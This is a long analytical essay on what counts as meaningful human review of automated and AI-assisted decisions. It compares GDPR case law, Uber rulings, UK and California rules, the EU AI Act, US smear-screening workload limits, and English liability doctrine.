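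Suppose a British employer uses software to reject 9,900 of 10,000 job applicants. If the employer admits that the software decides, it must tell the applicants and let them ask for a person to look again. If 2% of them ask and each second look takes ten minutes, that adds 33 hours. Spending ten minutes on each of the 9,900 applications before rejecting anyone would take 1,650 hours. Clicking through them at five seconds each would take about 14 hours, so this would be the quickest option if it counted as human involvement.

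### Article 22 and token review

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) listed three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects on the person or effects about as serious. The automatic refusal of an online credit application meets all three.

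*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions that allow a company to let software decide: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

If a person considers the case before the decision is made, the decision may therefore fall outside Article 22. Human review that happens only after a complaint is a safeguard, but the original decision was still automated. If software refuses 1,000 loans and 30 applicants complain, no human has considered the other 970 refusals.

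EU data protection authorities early on rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape the article by having an employee click "approve". The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) warn that a company cannot avoid the rules by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

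According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has supplied. Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved 663 debt complaints in a day, would probably have had the authority and competence, but he would have failed to assess all the data because he never saw Bock's credit card agreement.

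The guidelines are advice to companies and regulators, and they don't specify how long a review should take or how often a reviewer should disagree with the machine. The Dutch data protection authority tried to be more practical. Its July 2025 guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Under an earlier draft, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). That draft requirement is stricter than a written power to refuse, which both Gulko and Aventura's police officers had.

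### When a score is the decision

A bank can have a person handle a customer's case and still let software determine the outcome. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information, and that the companies buying its scores made the decisions.

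If that argument had succeeded, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have made a decision, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that treating the score as merely preparatory would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22".

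In December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The scoring would still count as an automated decision if a loan officer signed the refusal.

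The ruling focuses on what happens to applicants, which is harder to stage than a signature. But it doesn't specify how strongly the machine output must influence the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges did not need to measure this influence because they relied on the German court's description.

Meaningful human involvement would be difficult to measure. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. A careful loan officer who had never seen the scores might have refused 95 of the same applicants, so the high refusal rate is weak evidence of deference. Cases where the file contradicts the score would be more informative, such as when a low score comes from a debt the applicant has already paid. If officers still refuse nearly all of those loans, they are deferring to the score.

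### Uber's two reviewers

Courts in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, had already examined a more elaborate kind of human review. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software first checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the information from the software.

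As described, Uber's process is better than most of the reviews in the previous section. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* adds that the two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention. The drivers had not contested Uber's account of its process, according to EU Law Analysis (2021).

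The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that result for three of the four drivers on April 4, 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber described manual investigations by its team in Kraków, Poland, but gave no examples or figures for cases where the team spoke to a driver before deciding whether to make a block permanent. Uber also had not explained how its employees influenced these decisions, and nothing showed that it had contacted the three drivers. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

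The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, and the court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough.

An interview is decent evidence of meaningful involvement because the driver might say something that the software could not know. But Uber could add a two-minute call to every case and still close the same accounts. An analyst could also investigate a fraud flag properly from trip and payment records without speaking to anyone. The court's more useful step was to expect Uber to show what its reviewers had done, since Uber had the records. The drivers won because Uber could not support its description of that work. In *Schulte*, by contrast, LinkedIn's opponents had to find a fault in its document review before they could see its test results.

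The classification also determined what the drivers could find out. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. For those decisions, a company must disclose the factors it considered and, in general terms, their weights, with enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. In a linked case, the court rejected an attempt by Ola, another ride-hailing company, to withhold all such information as a trade secret.

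The interviewed driver therefore got no explanation, because a human had taken part in the decision. Metikoš thinks it is a mistake to limit explanations to fully automated decisions, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. Austria's data protection authority had already taken the broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that wants to avoid explaining its algorithm has another reason to add a human reviewer.

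Uber did not comply promptly with the appeal ruling. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, reports that a court ordered the payment later in 2023 and added €4,000 for each further day of delay.

### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026, the Dutch authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for decisions made between 2018 and 2022. More than 170 French drivers had complained through a human rights group. The French regulator, CNIL, passed the complaint on, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and blocked drivers with low customer ratings either temporarily or permanently.

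Uber disputes this. A spokesperson told Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the company's policies include human reviews. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, reports that Uber says the suspensions were brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), confirms that Uber has appealed.

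The fine shows that breaking the prohibition can be expensive, but it does little to clarify when review becomes meaningful, because the authority found that there was no reviewer. The appeal could help answer that question if Uber proves that people examined the permanent deactivations.

Other decisions happen too fast for a person to review. On September 2, 2026, drivers launched a class action against Uber in Amsterdam, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"*. A court document, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, sets out their claim that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software set the pay for each ride and choose which driver gets it. If the court decides that these decisions affect drivers significantly, Uber will need one of the legal exceptions, since having a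 person review each offer would keep passengers waiting and would hardly be practical.

The EU may also loosen the prohibition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that under the proposal, a human's ability to make a decision would not prevent a company from leaving it to software.

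### The UK's new definition

Britain has already made a similar change. Since February 5, 2026, its version of the GDPR has generally allowed significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health or ethnicity.

A decision is solely automated under the new law if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The *Data Protection Act 2018* contains a parallel definition for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not mention the reviewer's skill, authority or time.

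The safeguards must let people find out about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Law enforcement bodies can skip these steps for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect may never learn that software made the original decision, so the quality of that review could be their only protection.

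If Parliament approves, ministers can also make regulations on whether particular kinds of review count as meaningful. They could use this power to stop companies relying on five-second approvals, or to declare a fairly light review sufficient.

For now, most of the detail has to come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from March 31 to May 29. The final version had not appeared by November 13, when ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO asked for evidence about AI agents to help write the code.

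The ICO's draft guidance requires human involvement to be active and not tokenistic, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* adds that businesses should thoroughly assess the level of human involvement and be cautious about letting a tool make the final decision rather than just analyse candidates' data.

The draft also excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* gives the example of accepting or declining payment cards by type, where a person has decided everything in advance. The exclusion would be hard to justify for a model that combines 200 facts about a job applicant, even if a manager chose the cutoff score, because the manager has decided how many people to reject but not which ones.

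Some decisions are significant only for certain people. An automatic freeze on a bank account could leave one customer unable to pay rent and barely inconvenience another. The draft encourages companies to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell who would be significantly affected and who would not.

### What employers actually do

On the day it published the draft, the ICO reported on its discussions with about 30 employers. It had spoken to them between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO found that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" without realising it. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* explains that these employers are therefore covered by the rules and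 need more safeguards.

An employer could easily make this mistake. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50, the recruiter can truthfully say that people choose everyone the company hires. But the software alone rejected the other 950 applicants. Florida drivers were not harmed when a camera company wrongly set aside an image, but an applicant whom the software wrongly sets aside may lose a job.

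Companies' survey answers about their own practice are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research on businesses that use AI, in which 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. Only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, compared with 10% of large ones.

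These surveys covered more businesses than the ICO's discussions and included some AI that didn't make decisions about people, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. But the 84% is self-reported, and the recruitment findings suggest that companies can misjudge this. The ICO also notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", which it takes to mean that people are still involved in many of them, though some of those people may be recruiters who read only the top 50.

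Even regulators use the terms inconsistently. The same document reports that 55% of AI applications in UK finance involved automated decision-making, but that only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures are hard to reconcile if automated decision-making means a decision without meaningful human involvement, so the survey probably counted any system that automates part of a decision.

### What a reviewer must know and do in California

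California's test is more detailed about the reviewer. The state's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare. A business that uses the technology for these decisions must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

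The rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Section 7001 of the regulations counts a person as involved only if that person

1. knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision,
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

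A reviewer who sees only a score would have trouble meeting the second condition. A landlord's employee who rejects applicants because a screening program marked them "high risk" would also have to consider other relevant information, such as references or proof of income. Understanding the output is a separate requirement. If "high risk" means a 10% chance of missed rent, an employee who reads it as 90% does not know how to use the label, however long they spend on the file.

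But a reviewer can meet all three conditions and still agree with the machine out of habit. The regulations do not require the business to test whether its reviewers find mistakes. They are also narrower than the agency's 2024 draft, which covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The *SCHUFA* ruling can cover a score that strongly influences a bank's decision, while California's rules do not apply to a bank's use of the same score if a properly informed employee analyses it and makes the decision.

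California also lets businesses, in many cases, skip the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Appeals are likely to be cheaper than reviewing everyone in advance, as they were for the British employer. The reviewer concentrates on cases where someone has alleged a mistake, so people who never appeal get no review.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

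The EU's AI Act removes much of the incentive to overstate a reviewer's role, because a company cannot avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, needs human oversight even if a person makes every final decision. Providers can argue that a system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but that exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

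The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division makes sense because an employer can train a recruiter but cannot add an override button to software it has bought.

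The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also uses Article 14 as a guide to privacy law. Its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that the article treats human oversight as protection against the harmful effects of algorithms.

Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output. A maker might meet this duty with a warning in the instructions, a training module or a screen that shows how confident the system is. It is unclear whether any of these would help. In the mammography experiment, even radiologists with long experience rated fewer than half the images correctly when the suggested rating was wrong. Reviewers can know about automation bias without noticing it in their own work. Neither article requires a company to count the errors its overseers miss.

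The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree. Uber's rule also required two employees, but the appeal court had no evidence that either did much.

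Companies do not yet have to meet these duties. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, a European job applicant who suspects a token review will mainly have to rely on the GDPR.

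### Counting slides

American rules on cervical screening are an example of a numerical standard. In a smear test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory technician called a cytotechnologist examines them under a microscope. Most slides are normal, and a dangerous one may contain only a few abnormal cells among many thousands. A technician who hurries can miss them without anybody noticing for years.

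In 1987 the journalist Walt Bogdanich reported in the Wall Street Journal that some laboratories overloaded their technicians and paid them by the slide, which rewarded speed. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Detailed regulations followed in 1992, and the main ones on smears are now in 42 CFR 493.1274.

One person may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, even across several laboratories, and must spread 100 slides over at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each technician, based on their performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The regulation forbids laboratories from treating 100 as a target.

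A second person must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smear cases that technicians have called negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The selection must include randomly chosen cases and women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. If a woman has a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. Everyone who reads smears also takes a yearly test, usually on ten slides with known answers, and needs 90% to pass.

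Imaging software complicated the count. One widely used system scans each slide and shows the technician 22 areas that look most likely to contain abnormal cells. If those areas all look normal, the technician can clear the slide without examining the rest. If anything looks suspicious, the technician examines the whole slide. Federal regulators count the work like this:

| Work on a slide | Counts as | Most slides in eight hours |
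|---|---|---|
| Whole slide, without the software's areas | 1 | 100 |
| The software's areas only | 0.5 | 200 |
| The software's areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 | 66 |

A technician who checked only the areas the software selected on 80 slides, and both those areas and the full slide on another 40, would reach the limit at 120 slides. The limit allows an average of 2.4 minutes for a slide cleared from the selected areas alone and 7.2 minutes for one that needs a full examination.

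Counting the extra work against the allowance is fairer to a careful technician than counting every slide equally. But it could create a bad incentive in a laboratory that cares mainly about volume, because each decision to look further uses as much of the day's allowance as clearing two slides from the software's areas. The ban on treating the maximum as a target is therefore at least as important as the maximum itself.

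The 10% re-examination catches few missed slides, and one year's results don't reliably distinguish better technicians from worse ones. Suppose that a technician reads 10,000 slides a year, of which 200 are abnormal, and misses 20 of those. A random 10% check would include about two of the 20. If a colleague missed 40, the check would include about four. By chance, the check would include four or more of the better technician's misses about one year in seven, and two or fewer of the worse one's about one year in four. Even if the second reader never made a mistake, most patients whose abnormal slides were missed would still receive negative results.

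The check still helps the women whose slides it corrects, and it gives a laboratory data to combine with biopsy results and the yearly test. Its effect on cancer is harder to isolate, because deaths from cervical cancer in the United States had been falling for decades before the rules, and laboratories later adopted tests for the virus that causes most cases and better ways of preparing slides. The slide limit's clearest achievement is making it illegal for a laboratory to assign a technician several hundred slides a day and describe the results as reviewed.

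### The tests compared

| Test | Competence | Authority | Information | Time | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Able to change the decision properly | Can change it | All relevant data | No minimum | None required |
| *SCHUFA* | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Influence of the score, but not accuracy |
| Amsterdam appeal court on Uber | Not decisive | Not decisive | Evidence of real investigation or contact with the driver | No minimum | None required |
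| UK statute | Not specified | Not specified | Extent of profiling is relevant | No minimum | None required |
| California | Can interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | Output and other relevant information | No minimum | None required |
| EU AI Act | Competence and training | Can override or stop the system | System's abilities and limits, and automation bias | No minimum | No count of reviewers' errors |
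| US smear rules | Professional qualifications and a yearly test | Can clear a slide, but a pathologist must confirm abnormal ones | The slide and available patient history | At least eight hours for 100 slides | 10% of negatives re-examined, plus a yearly test |

The privacy and AI rules mostly describe a person who could review a decision properly. An organisation can meet much of that description with a job title, a training certificate and access to the file. The smear rules also limit each reviewer's workload and require later checks for mistakes. American laboratories need federal certification, so inspectors can ask for records of the workload and the checks even if no patient has complained.

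Privacy regulators would find it difficult to copy all of this. Their rules cover loans, jobs, benefits and drivers' accounts, and a minimum review time that suits a complicated loan would be far too long for a duplicate application. Smear screening also has something close to a right answer, because experts can reread a slide and compare it with a biopsy, whereas nobody can observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A regulator could still ask a second recruiter to review the application without seeing the first decision, but the two may disagree even if both reviewed it carefully.

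## Who shapes the standard before a court rules?

US regulations limit a technician who screens smears to 100 slides a day. Few other reviewers have a numerical limit, and few courts have ruled on how carefully they should work. In the meantime, software makers, employers, insurers and professional bodies write their own rules. Judges may later treat those rules as evidence of what careful people do, even though the organizations that wrote them often had a stake in how strict the standard would be.

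### From the manual to the courtroom

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that marks fractures on X-rays, and its instructions tell radiologists to verify every result. Including that instruction costs the company almost nothing and could save it money if a hospital sues over a faulty program. English courts can reduce a claimant's damages if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects such reductions mainly in commercial disputes, for example when a user ignores the instructions supplied with an AI system or fails to step in when errors first appear. A hospital whose radiologists had not verified the results might therefore recover less.

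The hospital copies the instruction into its own policy and adds a box marked "AI output reviewed" to the screen where radiologists write their reports. Its insurer then takes an interest in how radiologists check the AI's output. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, expect insurers of professional firms to ask how their clients use AI and what checks they have. Insurers have a reason to ask soon because many existing insurance policies may not clearly cover or exclude losses from AI, a problem that Clyde & Co call "silent AI". An insurer can't watch a radiologist read X-rays, but it can ask for the hospital's policy and the share of reports with the box ticked.

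A professional body may advise all radiologists to record their review of machine output. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that guidance on AI from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors will shape how courts judge surveyors. Courts already use medical guidance this way. *The role of clinical guidelines* reports that Australian courts treat guidelines and protocols as evidence of accepted practice, which is often important when expert witnesses disagree.

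When a patient with a missed fracture sues, the experts cite the instructions, the policy and the guidance to show what responsible radiologists do. If the judge agrees, the tick becomes part of the standard of care, even though nobody in this hypothetical hospital has counted how many fractures the radiologists miss.

Real disputes are not always so easy for the employer. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Clinical guidelines and the law of negligence* describes an English case about a 400 mg dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, which followed the hospital's own intensive care protocol but not the national guidance from NICE. The patient argued that the doctor should have followed NICE and that the hospital was negligent for using its protocol, which everyone agreed was badly worded. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell also warn that following professional guidance does not give complete protection, because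 *Bolitho* lets a judge reject even a consensus that makes no sense.

Och expects American claimants to use companies' own AI policies and public statements against them, as standards that the companies set for themselves and then failed to meet. She advises companies to adopt realistic policies that they can show they follow. This is sensible advice, but a company can much more easily keep a promise to have someone sign off on machine output than a promise to find the errors in it.

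### The cases that judges never see

Most claims settle, so judges rule on an unrepresentative few. Suppose a hospital group faces 100 claims over missed fractures and has a complete record of the review in 50 of them and no record in the rest. It settles 48 of the claims without records, because the missing records would look bad in court, and 40 of the claims with records. Judges then decide 12 cases, ten of which have complete records. A lawyer who read only the judgments would think the group usually kept records, although it did so only half the time.

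The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that an organisation facing many similar lawsuits can settle the ones likely to produce an unwelcome precedent and fight the ones it expects to win. An injured patient usually has a single case and little reason to turn down a good offer for the sake of a clearer rule.

Insurers see settled claims as well as judgments. An insurer with data on all 100 claims could work out which checks are associated with fewer missed fractures and charge less to hospitals that use them. The questions it asks hospitals would then be better evidence of good review than case law. But if it mainly wants claims that are easy to defend, it will ask hospitals for records.

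### What the taskforce said

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce tried to describe the law before these cases reach court. Six barristers drafted its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* in consultation with eight other experts, according to the official summary by Lavy and colleagues. The taskforce consulted on a draft in January and February 2026 and published the final version in July. The statement defines AI as "technology that is autonomous" and concludes that existing English law can deal with most of the harm AI causes. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team deliberately gave no opinion on what the law should be.

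According to the statement, a professional who does not oversee an AI system's output is "likely to be found negligent" (Legal Futures, *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*). *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that a lawyer could breach the duty to oversee output by giving a client one output without reviewing it, or by failing to deal with the risk of errors and bias in the system as a whole. Professionals must also understand a tool well enough to explain broadly how it works, and make sure that someone has tested it for the task.

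None of this specifies how long a reviewer should spend checking the output. Clyde & Co quote the statement's view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and that a court will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done, which leaves the question to the professions.

The statement also gives professionals a reason to keep notes, because it suggests that courts could follow *Keefe*, the case about missing noise assessments, when a professional should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable and did not. According to Hughes-Williams and Brain, Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the taskforce, has repeatedly told lawyers to check AI output and to be able to prove they did so with "a clear audit trail".

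In a lecture in Sydney, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) said that the first rule for AI in legal work is that nobody should use its output without human checking. But he predicted that if a judge receives 1,000 decisions prepared by a machine, pressure of time and money will "inevitably" lead the judge to approve what the machine recommends. Checking 1,000 decisions at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, but a judge could approve them all in an afternoon and still leave an audit trail.

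The test for failing to use AI is whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have used it. Besides the radiologist and the auditor, the statement gives the example of a solicitor who does not tell a client that AI could help review a large volume of documents. The solicitor is at fault only for not giving this advice, and the client could still decide to pay for human reviewers.

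### Does the statement count as law?

The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expect judges to find it persuasive. English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier work. The taskforce published a statement on cryptoassets in November 2019, and the next month the High Court relied on it in *AA v Persons Unknown* to treat bitcoin as property. An insurer had paid hackers a ransom in bitcoin and wanted to freeze part of it. The hackers were not in court to dispute the taskforce's analysis.

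The new statement will probably influence practice before a judge considers it. Within weeks, law firms were using it to advise hospitals, solicitors and insurers. If those clients start documenting every use of AI, experts will be able to testify in a few years that competent professionals do so. The statement was meant to describe the law, but it could also change it, because the law in this area depends partly on what professionals do.

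The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the draft, called the radiologist example "overly simplistic". The association thinks that leaving a cutting-edge tool unused is unlikely to be negligent, and that a tool becomes the required standard only after large studies show its benefit and it is recommended by clinical guidelines and bodies such as the royal colleges. The taskforce kept the example in the final version. The two positions are closer than they look, since a tool that everyone agrees is "extremely effective" would probably be supported by such studies. But the association's account is more useful to a hospital, which can check for those studies and recommendations. A&O Shearman raise a different concern, suggesting that the choice between suitable tools should surely be a matter for the professional's judgment.

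The association also thought the draft understated the difficulty of proving causation. An injured person may be unable to show why an AI system went wrong, and a law firm that doesn't know how a court will treat that gap in the evidence takes a large risk by accepting the case. If firms turn these clients away, courts will not hear the cases that would settle the question.

The final version offers more help, saying that a court could ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage when the harm had several causes, none of which was necessary or sufficient on its own. A patient whose cancer was missed could try to use this approach against both a careless radiologist and a careless developer, but would still need evidence that each contributed. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group, says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that opaque decisions and highly autonomous systems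 remain the hardest problems.

### When having a policy counts as obeying the law

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying how employers helped define the law they were supposed to obey. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in broad terms but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Employers came to see these structures as compliance, and then judges did too. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

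In sexual harassment law, for example, many employers already had complaint procedures when the Supreme Court made such procedures part of a legal defence in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* in 1998. Under those rulings, an employer can sometimes avoid liability for harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. Having a procedure does not guarantee the defence. Boca Raton lost after failing to give its policy to the lifeguards who needed it.

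In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who only mentioned an employer's structures, judges who thought them relevant, and judges who deferred to them. Judges deferred when they inferred from the existence of a procedure that the employer had not discriminated, without considering whether the procedure was any good. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the employees suing had little power, and when the legal theory required judges to rule on features of the employer that nobody could observe directly.

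Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same data to study who won. Employers won more often when judges accepted their compliance structures uncritically. This does not prove that deference caused the wins. A judge who already thinks an employer innocent has a reason to praise its grievance procedure, and some employers with procedures may have discriminated less. The researchers studied written opinions, so they could not see disputes that settled or that employees never took to court.

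### Would judges treat human review the same way?

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) sets out the full theory. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor who reviewed the book, identified three conditions that encourage purely symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear measures of outcomes, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules for everyone else. The law on human review is ambiguous and has many intermediaries.

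Fields differ in how easily a reviewer's error can be shown. Anyone can look up an invented citation, and a biopsy can show that a radiologist missed a tumour, so the patient does not have to ask a judge to infer the error from the hospital's culture. Hiring software is closer to Edelman's cases, because a rejected applicant has no such test. Judges are therefore more likely in hiring than in radiology to accept a review procedure without examining whether it works. Rejected applicants also tend to have less power than the companies that reject them.

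The rulings so far are mixed. The Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's unchallenged account of its review, but the appeal court asked for proof. The judge in *Weltman* accepted a process, but only after hearing what the lawyers did. McNulty was not impressed by the checks that preceded Gulko's four-second review. *Schulte* is the closest to Edelman's pattern because LinkedIn did not have to reveal its elusion rate, but the judge was deciding who could see the evidence, not whether the review was accurate.

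A handful of decisions is too few to show a trend, whereas Edelman's data covered 35 years. In employment law, judges deferred more to employers' compliance structures as those structures became familiar. If the same happens with AI, today's rulings may be stricter than later ones, because judges still find the technology unfamiliar enough to ask questions about it.

Deference is also reasonable when the process works. A judge who accepts a document review backed by a well-run sample is relying on evidence. Edelman's criticism applies to judges who accept a process merely because it exists.

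### Blaming the nearest person

An instruction to verify every result also determines in advance who will look responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the term "moral crumple zone", which did not fit McGee, in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

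One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so for more than two hours the operators did not realise that it was open. The operators took much of the blame, although other people had designed the light and the training.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear example. An Uber test car hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. It also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away because she was distracted by a phone. Uber settled with members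 of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have braked, so she was not blamed for something entirely outside her control. But because of the settlement, no civil court weighed her share of the fault against Uber's, and the criminal case covered only hers.

A radiologist who must "verify every result" from software that detects patterns humans cannot see is a better fit. An insurance doctor who has two seconds per claim is too, if the employer set that pace.

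### When nobody was careless

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), the law professor Andrew Selbst worried that people harmed by AI-assisted decisions may get no compensation if the user was not careless. Negligence law asks people to guard against harm they could reasonably foresee. Selbst argues that users often cannot foresee when an AI system will make an error, because it works from statistical patterns that may not match any human reasoning. People also have limited attention, so a standard based on ordinary human ability may excuse them for missing errors that nearly everyone would miss.

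Elish fears that the human will get too much blame and Selbst fears too little, but both problems can occur in the same case. A hospital could fire a radiologist for failing to verify a result, and a court could then deny the patient compensation because no competent radiologist would have caught the error.

Courts may not require that a user could have foreseen the particular error. Och thinks the central question will often be whether people should have anticipated the general kind of risk. Invented facts and overreliance are now well-known risks. A lawyer cannot predict which citation a chatbot will invent, but can look up every citation. This answers Selbst where checking is easy and effective. It doesn't help with a scan in which a human can see nothing, because a doctor who knows that 1% of the results are wrong still doesn't know which ones.

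### Moving the blame to makers and employers

If the reviewer could not have caught the error, a court can consider the role of whoever designed the system or arranged the work. The Miami jury did this when it gave Tesla a third of the blame for McGee's crash. The taskforce's statement describes several ways a court in England could do the same.

An NHS trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot pass on. A&O Shearman explain that the trust could be liable for harm caused by a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Selbst's uncompensated patient could therefore sue the trust without proving that the radiologist was careless, though a solicitor's client may not have the same protection.

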